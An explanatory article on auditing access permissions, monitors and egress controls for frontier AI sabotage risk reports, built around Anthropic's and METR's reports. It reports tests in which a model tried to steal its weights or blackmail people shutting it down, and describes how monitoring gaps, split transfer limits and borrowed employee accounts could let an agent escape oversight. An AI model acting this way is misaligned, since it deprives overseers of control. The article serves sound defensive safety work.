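# Auditing Security Infrastructure and Permissions for a Frontier Model's Safety Case

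## What a permissions audit contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have begun to write them for their own systems. The argument covers the model's capabilities and tendencies, as well as the computers, accounts and people around it. A model working inside the company that built it may be able to read source code, edit training data, start jobs on scarce hardware or send files to the internet, and the harm it could do depends on which of these actions the controls around it allow. In a permissions audit, auditors find this out by listing who and what can reach each resource and testing the list against the real systems. They then compare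 the result with the assumptions in the safety case.

The main documented example concerns Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. That October, Anthropic (2025) completed its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report. The report defines "sabotage risk" as the risk that the model's own misaligned actions (actions that conflict with what its developer intended) contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. The company wrote the report as practice, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, would require such an argument only for a more capable model.

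### Why Anthropic called it a risk report

Anthropic had adopted a stricter standard in its 2024 sketches of future safety cases. That standard came from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, and requires the evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe in one particular use and setting. Ideally, according to the sketches, the argument would end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The Opus 4 assessment contains no such bound, because the team did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one.

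Anthropic's staff gave two reasons for choosing the weaker title "risk report" over "safety case". In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the document, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that "safety case" might imply that the company had reached a risk level fixed in advance, whereas they meant to set out the existing level. In a November 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025) said that AI safety has nothing yet comparable to the evidence behind safety cases in older fields. Those rest on rigorous methods and decades of frequency statistics, such as how often a given valve fails.

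The more modest title doesn't reduce the need for accurate security facts. A document that sets out the existing level of risk partly describes the existing set-up, so an error about who can write to a training dataset makes the document wrong, even if no one ever misuses that access.

### One file and three ways to open it

Access control is the set of rules that determine who may do what on a computer. The scheme used in Unix-like operating systems is enough to show the difficulty. Every file has an owner and a group. The owner or an administrator can set three permissions separately for the owner, members of the group and everybody else: read (see the contents), write (change them) and execute (run the file as a program).

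Suppose a file contains the rules a training pipeline uses to discard documents. An engineer, Ana, owns the file, and its group consists of thirty colleagues who work on data. Ana can read and write the file, the group can only read it, and everyone else has no access, which the system displays as `rw-r-----`. Three other principals (identities to which a company can grant access) can also read the file. Ben, a member of the group, can read the rules but not change them. The nightly pipeline runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, and can read the rules because somebody once added that account to the group. The third principal is an agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, which Ana started from her own terminal to tidy some code. The operating system has no separate category for models and treats the agent's process as Ana's, so the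 agent can rewrite the discard rules even though nobody decided that a model should have that right.

Suppose next that someone hurrying to fix a failed job gives the group write access. The displayed permissions change by one letter, to `rw-rw----`. Thirty people can now alter what future models learn from, and so can the service account and any agent that one of the thirty starts. Nothing breaks, so nobody has a reason to look. Security engineers use the term "effective permission" for what a principal can actually do, counting access through groups, inherited rights, borrowed credentials and other programs. The hurried fix violates the rule of least privilege, which is that each principal gets only the access its task needs.

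Real developers have larger versions of this arrangement. Anthropic reported that most technical employees had access broad enough to collect substantial amounts of sensitive information, and that they could use Claude-based agents with similar access. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had stronger protection. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its datacentres and required two-party control, in which a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action. An agent used by one of these employees could therefore face a serious barrier to the weights but almost none to other sensitive information.

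### The permission that nobody was tracking

A remark in Bowman's talk made public the connection between such details and a safety argument. He said Anthropic's six-month exercise had suggested repairs, including one for a file-permissions issue that no one had been tracking and that proved "load bearing in 2 or 3 of the threat pathways". A threat pathway is a route by which a model's actions could set up a later catastrophe, such as copying its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic's report covers nine. A claim is load-bearing when its failure would change the conclusion of the safety case.

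Bowman did not identify the issue or the pathways. He said that the company should intervene but did not say how. It is also unclear how the issue affected the safety argument. The argument may have depended on a restriction that nobody was maintaining, or an overly broad permission may have undermined safeguards it depended on. One remark in a talk is also weak evidence of how often developers would find such issues if they looked.

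The issue is still informative. Bowman says it became clear through work on the safety argument, when people asked what a misaligned model might do and what would stop it. The company had not been tracking it in its ordinary operations. The issue was also relevant to more than one pathway, which raises the possibility of a common-cause failure, where one fault disables several safeguards that the authors had counted as separate.

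### The plan with three arguments

In Anthropic's 2024 safety case sketches, the author called lack of capability probably the cleanest argument that existing models would not cause a catastrophe. The sketches considered future models for which nobody could make that argument, and the author judged that none of the sketches fully dealt with sabotage. One obstacle was that a model able to undermine safety tests might undermine the tests a developer would use to clear it.

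The plan Bowman described as the starting point for Opus 4 had three largely independent parts. Evidence about capability would show that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage. Evidence about alignment would show that it did not intend to. Evidence about control would show that, even if it tried, people would notice and step in before anything too bad happened.

Such a plan is attractive partly because three arguments are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them. If, for illustration, each had a one in ten chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong one time in a thousand. This calculation holds only if no single fact can undermine two of the arguments.

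The capability argument had become dubious for simple acts. Bowman said that with no monitoring and nobody trying to stop them, models "can just do a lot of quite scary things". Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. These errors are evidence that it would struggle with long, intricate plots, but much weaker evidence that it would struggle with a single act. Anthropic itself says that leaking a document an agent can already open takes little sophistication or sustained effort.

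METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic invited to check its reasoning, found a related gap. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR noted that this difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions, and that existing systems might conceivably be capable of sabotage if there were none. For example, the skill an agent needs to corrupt a dataset depends on whether it has to get a change past a reviewer or can simply save the file. A claim that a model cannot carry out some act of sabotage therefore already includes a claim about permissions, so the capability and control arguments were never as independent as the plan required.

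Bowman thought the alignment argument almost worked. He was fairly convinced that the models of 2025 had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out the rare case in which some context shifts a model out of its normal character and the model gets an opportunity to do damage within the same transcript.

Control failed for a more practical reason. Developers knew what a good argument would look like, but Bowman said that neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to support one, and that the trade-offs around privacy, infrastructure and response time were "still fairly rough". Claude Code, the internal tool that most often gave Claude the power to act directly, required users to approve novel commands by default. But Anthropic conceded that it did not deploy such precautions consistently enough to give substantial assurance against leaks.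 Its pilot monitoring covered a large majority of internal Claude Code use, but it worked offline, so it was better suited to discovering actions than to preventing them.

Anthropic made a few dozen small claims instead of three large arguments. For each pathway, it then argued over a couple of pages that the relevant claims together implied a low risk, and rated each mitigating factor (a reason why the pathway is less likely to succeed) as weak, moderate or strong. Small claims are easier to check than large ones, but the same claim may support the reasoning on several pathways. A reader who takes the pathways one at a time can easily miss, for example, that several rely on the same assumption about who can write to a particular store of data.

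### If the model has no harmful goals

One could object that a permissions audit is misplaced effort. If a model has no harmful goals, its write access to a dataset is no more alarming than a careful colleague's, and the staff time would do more good in alignment research. There is respectable evidence for that premise. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic used well over a dozen behavioural evaluations and testing techniques, along with hundreds of hours of human interaction with the models, and found no significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals.

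The objection nearly succeeds for some pathways. In three of the nine, Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of propensity for the behaviour in question as a strong mitigating factor. Each of those three requires misaligned actions with moderate or high frequency, which a model without stable bad goals is unlikely to sustain. Anthropic rated the same factor as moderate in the other six pathways, four of which require only a few misaligned actions.

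The rating is lower because of a caveat Anthropic attached to its own claim. Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions, but it might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. In extreme simulated situations, with prompts that encouraged strategic reasoning, testers sometimes saw the model try to steal its own weights or blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. It nearly always described these actions openly.

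Rare behaviour is hard to exclude by testing. In one small evaluation, Anthropic gave the model instructions like those of Claude Code and had it come across documents that appeared to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios run ten times each. If the 110 runs were independent, the true leak rate in such situations could still be as high as about 2.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so the real upper bound is higher. Anthropic wrote that its methods were far from able to decisively rule out rare instances of a behaviour that fits within a single transcript, and that a handful of successful leaks could have an outsized effect.

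Permissions affect how much damage a lapse can do. A lapse in a session that can reach only a scratch folder would do little harm, but the same lapse in a session with an engineer's full rights could expose a codebase. A developer also cannot assume that the model would return to its usual good conduct afterwards. In tests that placed Opus 4 on an outside server with altered instructions, the model was very likely to pursue whatever goals those instructions set and seemed unlikely to report the theft.

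METR trusted the alignment evidence somewhat less than Anthropic did. Its reviewers thought the model could have learned to recognise tests, or to pursue misaligned aims, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch. They considered this unlikely in so limited a model and agreed that the overall risk was very low. Later work has not removed the caveat about context. In a 2026 follow-up to earlier experiments on misbehaving agents, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened downstream. These were staged, high-stakes simulations, so they show that the behaviour can occur but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still reported "limited context-dependent misalignment" alongside its finding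 of no dangerous coherent goals. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers.

Anthropic addressed the objection in the conclusion of its pilot report, where it called its findings on capability, alignment and safeguards "all load-bearing" and warned that a substantial change in any one of them could substantially increase the risk. Under the abandoned plan, each argument was supposed to stand by itself. In the argument Anthropic actually made, good alignment evidence is necessary but not sufficient. Permissions are part of the safeguards, and they can change while the model stays the same. An administrator who adds one account to a group may make the reasoning about several pathways outdated.

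## Turning threat pathways into questions about access

A large developer has far too many permissions for anyone to check them all with equal care. Threat pathways help auditors decide where to look, because each one describes an outcome that auditors can break down into steps. For each step, they ask what the model would have to access, which safeguard should stop it, and who could switch that safeguard off. The answers are facts about accounts, networks and approval rules that auditors can check on the real systems.

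For example, Anthropic argued in its pilot report that poisoning future models' training data would take much more data than a model could produce in one transcript, so a single lapse wouldn't be enough. But it allowed for an exception, in which the model also plants a malicious system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) in a widely used internal tool. An auditor therefore has to find out who can edit the system prompts of widely used internal tools, as well as who can write to the training data.

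### Nine pathways, then eight

Anthropic expected the overwhelming majority of the risk it was assessing to pass through one of its listed pathways or something similar. The pilot report has nine:

1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety research: the model deliberately does poor work on safety tasks, over and over.
2. Targeted sabotage of safety research: a few well-chosen bugs or altered experiments lead researchers astray.
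3. Code backdoors: the model hides weaknesses in software that later models can find and use.
4. Poisoning the training data of future models.
5. Leaks: the model puts internal documents or code on the open internet.
6. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation: the model copies weights to an outside server and keeps itself running there.
7. Persistent rogue internal deployment: the model runs an unmonitored instance of itself on the company's own systems.
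8. Research sabotage inside other well-resourced AI developers.
9. Decision sabotage within major governments: the model shapes the information that reaches officials.

For most pathways, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest single action would be. When a pathway required only a few easy actions, Anthropic felt more need to discuss the specific safeguards in place. Leaks were the only pathway it rated low on both frequency and complexity.

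Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists eight of the pilot report's nine pathways, omitting leaks. Anthropic's company-wide risk report from the same month lists the same eight. The discussion of pathways in the Opus 4.6 report doesn't explain the omission, but the pilot report suggests a reason. Anthropic wrote there that leaks were the pathway furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm, though also the least well mitigated and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. Leaving leaks out is reasonable in a report limited to catastrophe, but a permissions audit should include them because what an agent can read also affects its chances of succeeding on other pathways.

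### Ratings and audit questions

The table lists the security claim behind each pathway and the question that would test it. It gives Anthropic's rating for security where Anthropic rated it as a separate factor, and the rating for monitoring or data checks elsewhere. Each rating shows how much the factor adds to Anthropic's confidence that the pathway poses no major risk, so a well-built control can get a weak rating if it does little against that pathway.

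| Pathway | Claim relied on | Rating: pilot, then Opus 4.6 | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Users or automated monitors notice the model's stated intentions | Monitoring: weak, then weak | Which safety tasks can an agent finish without a person examining the work? |
| Targeted sabotage | Users, offline monitors and code review catch clumsy changes | Monitoring: moderate, then moderate | Who can alter experiments or results outside the reviewed codebase? |
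| Code backdoors | The company limits and monitors traffic to the internet and between clusters | Security: moderate, then moderate | Who can merge code without review or change the traffic rules? |
| Data poisoning | Automatic filters cover much of the data, and staff make spot checks | Data checks: moderate, then moderate | Who can write to a dataset after the filters have run? |
| Leaks | The company compartmentalises sensitive information | Security: weak, then pathway omitted | Which agents can read sensitive material and also send data outside? |
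| Self-exfiltration | Egress limits, two-party control and live monitoring protect the weights | Security: moderate, then weak | Who or what can read the weights and move them without a second person? |
| Rogue internal deployment | A long-running process becomes visible to the user whose permissions launched it | Security: weak, then no separate rating | Who can start long jobs or grant privileged model access, and who would notice? |
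| Sabotage at other developers | Operators notice clumsy or inexplicable actions | Monitoring: moderate, then moderate | What access do those developers give the model? |
| Sabotage in governments | Operators notice clumsy or inexplicable recommendations | Monitoring: moderate, then weak | Which decisions depend on the model's output, and who checks it? |

Access questions are of limited use for some rows. A model can do poor safety research without exceeding its permissions, so it is more useful to ask who reviews the work. In the pilot, Anthropic relied on people taking part in and reviewing every critical part of its research. It rated this a moderate mitigating factor in 2025 and a weak one for Opus 4.6. For the last two pathways, much of the relevant infrastructure belongs to other organisations, and a developer's auditors usually can't inspect it.

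Rogue deployment shows how a general question can miss part of a pathway. Anthropic described two forms: the model starts a complete instance on its own accelerator chips, or it obtains specially privileged access to the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The second form does not require reading the weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent it. The auditor therefore also has to find out who can grant privileged API access. The pilot's reassurance that a long-running process would become visible to the user is reasonable when that user is an engineer who checks her own jobs, but weaker if the process runs under a service account that nobody watches.

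Anthropic's later assessments raised the overall estimate of risk. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written in April about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the topics of that August report, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An overall rating combines all the pathways, so it doesn't show which control became less reliable.

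### Could the model copy its own weights?

To copy its weights out, a model would have to gain read access to them, move a very large amount of data off the company's network and finish before anyone stopped it. It would also need hardware and money to keep running afterwards. The copying deserves most of an auditor's attention because, as Anthropic pointed out in the Opus 4.6 report, outsiders might steal the weights from wherever the model had put them, even if the model failed to operate on its own.

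The auditor starts by listing everyone and everything that can read the weights. The list includes storage administrators and the programs that train, test or run the model, since those programs have to load the weights. Anthropic uses the term "sophisticated insiders" for people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, and it stated that its protections for Opus 4.6's weights did not extend to them. The list should therefore also include these insiders, service accounts with equivalent rights, and any agents that those people or accounts can start.

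Anthropic expected that Opus 4.6 would not get higher permissions than a single insider unless further safeguards were in place. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly agreed, but added that Claude presumably had a much larger surface than any one employee on which it might find exploits or gain privileges. METR classed this as a minor issue and removed it from its review of Anthropic's March revision.

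Anthropic describes two-party control as applying to requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Approving a request doesn't mean approving everything done with the access afterwards, so the auditor needs to know how long the access lasts and whether it permits copying or only loading. The auditor also needs to check whether the rule covers partly trained and compressed versions of the weights.

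Two-person approval is harder to apply to programs than to people. A job that loads the weights every night can't wait for someone to approve each run, so it may need standing access. Anyone who can change the job's code may then be able to use that access indirectly. The second person therefore has to approve changes to the code, and the auditor has to check that nobody can merge a change alone.

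Egress limits slow down copying the weights out of a network. If the weights occupy *S* bytes and the network lets out at most *r* bytes per second, the transfer takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. At 10 megabytes per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 200,000 seconds to copy, or about 56 hours. If the limit applied separately to each of 20 machines, the transfer could take less than three hours. The auditor therefore has to establish whether a limit covers a connection, a machine or a whole site.

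Where the limits apply also matters. In 2025 Anthropic described them as limits on data leaving its datacentres, while the Opus 4.6 report describes them as limits on data leaving "sensitive environments". An auditor would compare that boundary with a list of every place where a copy of the weights exists. Anthropic also reported a control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. The auditor would inspect the rules behind this control and the accounts that can edit them.

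A delay is useful only if someone can detect the transfer and stop it before it finishes. In the pilot, Anthropic said its monitoring might catch an attempt in progress, so that human specialists could intervene. In 2026 it gave the example of employees who watch for jobs using an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. An auditor would ask who receives the alert on a Sunday night and whether that person can cut the connection without finding a manager first.

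The offline monitoring of Claude Code doesn't settle that question. Anthropic says that, for more than 90 percent of employees, an automated supervisor ran on at least 10 percent of code edits and shell commands. The supervisor also examined earlier actions in those sessions, so it covered more than the sampling rate suggests. A researcher then read summaries of the remaining suspicious cases and about 20 transcripts a week. The monitoring could reveal a failed attempt in time for the company to strengthen its defences, but it could easily catch a successful one too late.

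The pilot's moderate rating for weight security was based on judgement. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evaluations of whether an Opus 4 agent, with the permissions of a typical technical employee, could get the weights out without someone stopping it. The company thought this "unlikely, though not impossible".

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered its ratings of three of the five factors that count against self-exfiltration. Detection went from strong to moderate, while weight security and the model's limited ability to support itself outside Anthropic's systems both went from moderate to weak. Lack of propensity and limited stakes stayed at moderate, and Anthropic still concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed that this pathway contributed little risk.

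Anthropic gave no reason for lowering the security rating, even though the same report describes ten notable controls on the weights. The model's improvement may be part of the explanation. The pilot's reassurance applied to agents that were less capable than human experts or knew little about the company's systems, and the same control gives less assurance against a better agent. Several of the controls also address a different attacker. Hardware keys, device authorisation and restrictions on network location make it hard for an outsider to use stolen credentials, but an agent that an engineer starts on an approved machine may already satisfy all three. The auditor therefore has to assess each control against this pathway, rather than rely on the number of controls.

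### Why leaks need a different question

At the same 10 megabytes per second, a 5-megabyte strategy document would leave the network in half a second. Egress limits designed for weights are nearly useless for such documents, and it would be impractical to require a colleague's approval every time someone opens one. In the pilot, Anthropic judged that ordinary compartmentalisation gave only modest assurance, because most technical staff and their agents had broad access. It considered its strict limits on retention, handling and employee access fairly strong protection for customer data, which suggests that it could enforce tight access rules where it chose to.

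Anthropic also investigates leaks it detects. The company thought this offered some assurance against a slow series of leaks but not against one large batch. It rated investigation a weak mitigating factor, along with the tendency of agents at the time to fail visibly when they used unfamiliar tools.

An auditor can hope for a short list of people and programs that can read the weights, but a list of everyone who can read internal documents might include most of the technical staff and would not help much in deciding what to fix. Looking for agents that can both read sensitive material and send data outside is more useful. A developer could remove either permission, but narrower read access slows research, and blocking outside connections prevents an agent from looking things up or using external services. The better choice will vary by task, so a single rule for all agents is unlikely to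 work well.

Read access also affects the self-exfiltration case. Anthropic counted on an agent's "limited knowledge of our systems" as one reason it would struggle to steal the weights. An agent that can search years of internal messages and infrastructure code may soon gain that knowledge. The auditor should check whether broad access to documents undermines the assumption, even when the safety case no longer treats leaks as a separate pathway.

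### Difficulty depends on the precautions

Anthropic's complexity estimates rely on similar assumptions. METR objected that the difficulty of an act probably depends on the company's precautions. This objection applied mainly to pathways 2 (targeted sabotage of safety research) and 4 (poisoning of training data). METR accepted that rogue deployments and autonomous operation seem highly complex.

METR classed the missing explanation as a significant issue, meaning one that introduces real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. It still agreed that both pathways contributed little risk. In its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked more broadly for Anthropic to state which capabilities sabotage requires, or how complex a task each pathway demands, in a form that tests could prove wrong. METR removed this issue too after Anthropic revised its report.

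An inventory of access routes is necessary because a model needs only one way in. Suppose three routes lead to a training dataset. A change on the first must pass a filter and a human reviewer. The second runs through a script that only two engineers can edit. The third is direct write access, which an old group still has because nobody revoked it. If the routes have difficulties *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, altering the dataset is only as hard as using the easiest route, min(*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃).

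Authors who know of only the first two routes will calculate min(*d*₁, *d*₂), which can equal or exceed the true value. An incomplete list of routes can therefore make sabotage look harder than it is, but never easier. Describing the filter and the reviewer in more detail doesn't correct this error, because it comes from the missing route.

Write access is only part of what poisoning requires. The model would also have to produce enough altered examples to influence its successor, and these would have to survive spot checks and later tests of the new model. So an overlooked permission might change a difficulty rating from moderate to low, or leave it unchanged. The people writing the safety case can't tell which until they know the permission exists.

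A full inventory may not have been essential for Opus 4. METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion even though the complexity estimates remained unexplained, and a rough estimate of difficulty is good enough when a model is as unreliable on long tasks as that one was. The margin was smaller for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. An error in the estimated difficulty is therefore more likely to matter. For this reason, the inventory has to start from each sensitive resource and record every principal that can reach it, including those that play no part in the routes the safety case describes.

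## Making the inventory

The inventory has one record for each sensitive resource, showing who and what can reach it, how they reach it and who would notice misuse. Auditors work in a fixed order because each step identifies what the next one examines. They need to know that a dataset exists before they can list the accounts that can write to it, and they need to know which accounts a monitor should watch before they can judge the monitor.

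### What to record, in order

The inventory starts with assets. Weights, training data and code are obvious, but evaluation results, logs and credentials are easy to leave off. Evaluation results are evidence in the safety case, so someone who can alter them can alter its conclusion. Investigators would rely on logs to work out what an agent had done. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act under a given identity and so reach other assets. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 very rarely used credentials in ways its user had not intended.

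The inventory next lists principals: employees, administrators, contractors, outside partners, service accounts and every kind of agent. Contractors can open a route to the model that the developer's own staff list doesn't show. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter commentary, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes safeguards for Claude Opus 4, requires partners that run the company's models to have equivalent security controls, but an auditor would still need to know which of a partner's staff can use the model.

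For each principal and asset, auditors then record what the principal may do and whether that right comes from ownership, a group, an administrative role or a temporary approval. An Anthropic employee who requests access to weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access later ends automatically. The record can therefore include an approver, a reason and an end time, which group membership often lacks. Auditors also have to distinguish how long a login lasts from how long a right lasts. Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities authenticate again every hour, which limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials, but a legitimate holder can log in again.

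Auditors list network routes to learn where data can go once a principal has it. The list covers which machines can exchange traffic, which can reach the internet and which rules limit that traffic. A developer may not already have this list. Anthropic called its egress controls a "forcing function" for understanding how data was leaving its internal systems, and said the work had also improved detection and response.

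The inventory should then list every way to change code or configuration, including deployment scripts, settings pages and direct edits on a server. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the shared codebases, which contain the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model also reviews proposed changes but can't block them. An auditor would therefore list the places where staff keep and run research code outside the shared codebases, since a change there could alter an experiment without being reviewed by a person or by Claude.

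For each monitor, auditors record what it examines, who receives its alerts, how quickly that person responds and what the person can stop. They also record what its designers meant it to catch. Anthropic's general security monitoring looks mainly for outside attackers and malicious employees. The company thinks this monitoring may also limit misaligned actions by a model, but it could make a stronger claim for a monitor built for that purpose.

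The last category is exceptions, meaning permitted departures from a rule. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and to make it easier to see whether staff were resolving them on time. Any large company will have some exceptions. Each needs an owner and an expiry date, because otherwise nobody is responsible for ending it and a temporary fix gradually becomes permanent. A safety case can reliably state that "all changes require review" only if someone has checked the list of exceptions.

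### A specimen entry

The entry below is invented. It continues the example of Ana's file of discard rules, after a colleague, trying to fix a failed job, has given the whole group write access to the file.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Rules that the training pipeline uses to discard documents; one live copy and a nightly backup |
| Asset owner | Ana, data team |
| Pathway affected | Poisoning the training data of future models |
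| Principals | Ana; thirty members of the data group, including Ben; the pipeline's service account; the backup program's service account; coding agents that any of these people start |
| Grants | Ana reads and writes as owner; the group reads and writes; the pipeline's account has the group's rights; the backup account reads through an administrative role |
| Network routes | Engineers' laptops and machines in the data cluster can reach the file; the internet can't |
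| Ways to change it | Save the file directly, with no review; or change the deployment script, which needs one reviewer |
| Monitor | An hourly job compares the live file with the last approved version |
| Person alerted | The data team's duty engineer, through a chat channel, on weekdays only |
| Exception | Group write access, granted on 2 March 2026 to fix a failed job; owner: Ben; expiry: 9 March; still active on 16 March |
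| Evidence | Interview with Ana, 12 March; permissions export, 16 March; 90 days of write logs |
| Unresolved | Ana believed the group could only read the file; the logs don't separate agents' changes from their users' |

The entry is specific enough for people to act on. Ben can remove the group's write access the same day, and the data team can decide whether an alert on a Saturday should wake someone. A statement that only the data team can change the rules would have been nearly true but of little use. Auditors can also sort the inventory by the pathways field to see which permissions bear on more than one pathway.

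### Agents that look like employees

Ana's coding agent runs under Ana's account, so the permissions export would not list it separately. Access lists can therefore correctly show which people have permissions but omit a large share of what uses those permissions.

The most extensive outside look at this problem is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation.

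Wiblin (2026) said in *Landmark new METR report*, a summary of METR's findings for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that agents run by a staff member can usually use that person's normal tools. These include ways to start cloud jobs, and some of those jobs may fall outside the monitoring meant for agents. An agent could obtain roughly as much computing power as its user could. For an auditor, permission to start a job is therefore also permission to create another principal. If the job runs under a service account, it can't be traced back to the agent and the staff member unless the logs record the connection.

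The evidence is uneven across the four companies because METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks but relied more on company-provided information at the other three. Wiblin reported that in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned to require multiparty approval, but it was unclear whether it had done so, and Meta had no such protection as far as Wiblin knew. An agent with an employee's permissions would face different barriers at different companies, so whoever makes the inventory can't assume that "employee-level access" means the same thing everywhere.

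An agent may start, edit twenty files and finish within ten minutes, so a weekly export of accounts would never include it. It makes more sense to list kinds of agent than individual ones, and to record for each kind the program that starts it, the identity it uses, its tools and credentials, its limits, its monitor and whether it can start further agents. Logs can then connect each session to one of these kinds and to a responsible person. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report's ten principles begin with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability, all of which are harder to achieve when an agent borrows a person's account.

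Two agents that use the same model may have very different limits. Anthropic wrote in its Opus 4.6 report that some, but not all, of its autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach. For the most common agents, safeguards were "evolving rapidly" and included combinations of sandboxes, lists of permitted websites, access to some internal tools, and monitors. Anthropic had not yet aimed those monitors at its sabotage pathways or evaluated them there. Employees also occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, usually with restricted tool permissions. A published summary can use words such as "some", "usually" and "occasionally", but the inventory has to replace them with counts and names.

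The inventory should also include each user's actual approval setting and shouldn't count an approval prompt as equivalent to a careful reviewer. Most of Anthropic's Claude Code users let it make code changes and run simple commands without asking. The company also thought that people reviewed the remaining requests with little caution because almost none were malicious.

One remedy would be to give every agent its own identity, which would make the logs much clearer and let administrators give an agent fewer rights than its user. But this wouldn't reduce anyone's access by itself. If a busy administrator copies all of Ana's rights to her agent's new account, the agent can still rewrite the discard rules, although the log will show which of them did it.

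### What a monitor covers

Besides the 10 percent minimum for code edits and shell commands, Anthropic gave two other descriptions of its Claude Code monitoring in the Opus 4.6 report: that it covers a large majority of internal use, and that it covers at least 10 percent of prompts by most users. All three may be true, but they suggest very different levels of coverage, so an auditor needs to know what the software actually samples.

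Suppose the software selects each edit or command independently with a probability of 10 percent. Because the supervisor also reads earlier actions, it examines a given action if the software selects that action or any later one. With *m* such opportunities, the probability that the supervisor examines the action is 1 − 0.9^*m*. This is 10 percent when *m* is 1, about 65 percent when *m* is 10 and about 96 percent when *m* is 30. If the software selected whole sessions instead, the probability would stay at 10 percent however long a session lasted. Only the 10 percent is guaranteed, because the higher figures depend on sampling details that Anthropic didn't publish.

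The employee coverage figure of more than 90 percent can also be misleading because of who it leaves out. A fairly small minority of Anthropic's staff had opted out of the monitoring, some because they used Claude Code with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. Their sessions may well be more sensitive than average. The figure also may not count agents that run under service accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal deployment surface, so the inventory should name the uncovered ones.

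Examining an action is also only the beginning. The supervisor flagged on the order of 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false alarms before the researcher reviewed what was left. The chance that a person learns of a harmful action is roughly

*P* = *c* × *r* × *f* × *h*,

where *c* is the chance that the supervisor examines it, *r* the chance that the supervisor then flags it, *f* the chance that the case survives the filter, and *h* the chance that the researcher recognises it.

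Anthropic had tested only *r*. In an early pilot evaluation, the supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic sessions containing subtle attacks, all 37 simpler attacks from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and 98 percent of 46 attacks from another set. It also caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to include harmful actions. With *c* at 65 percent and *r* at 91 percent, *P* is at most about 59 percent, and *f* and *h* can only lower it. Anthropic did not evaluate the filter or test the whole sequence. The monitor's inventory entry should show *f* and *h* as blank, because a reader who sees only the 91 percent would overestimate *P*.

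### Asking who would notice

Many of the facts an auditor needs aren't in any settings file. Bowman said that gathering information took up most of the last several months of work on the Opus 4 report. His team talked to hundreds of people about scenarios in which the model did something strange. They asked who would see it, whom that person would tell and how quickly those responsible would respond. They also asked which automated systems would raise an alert, whether anyone would get paged and what would happen automatically.

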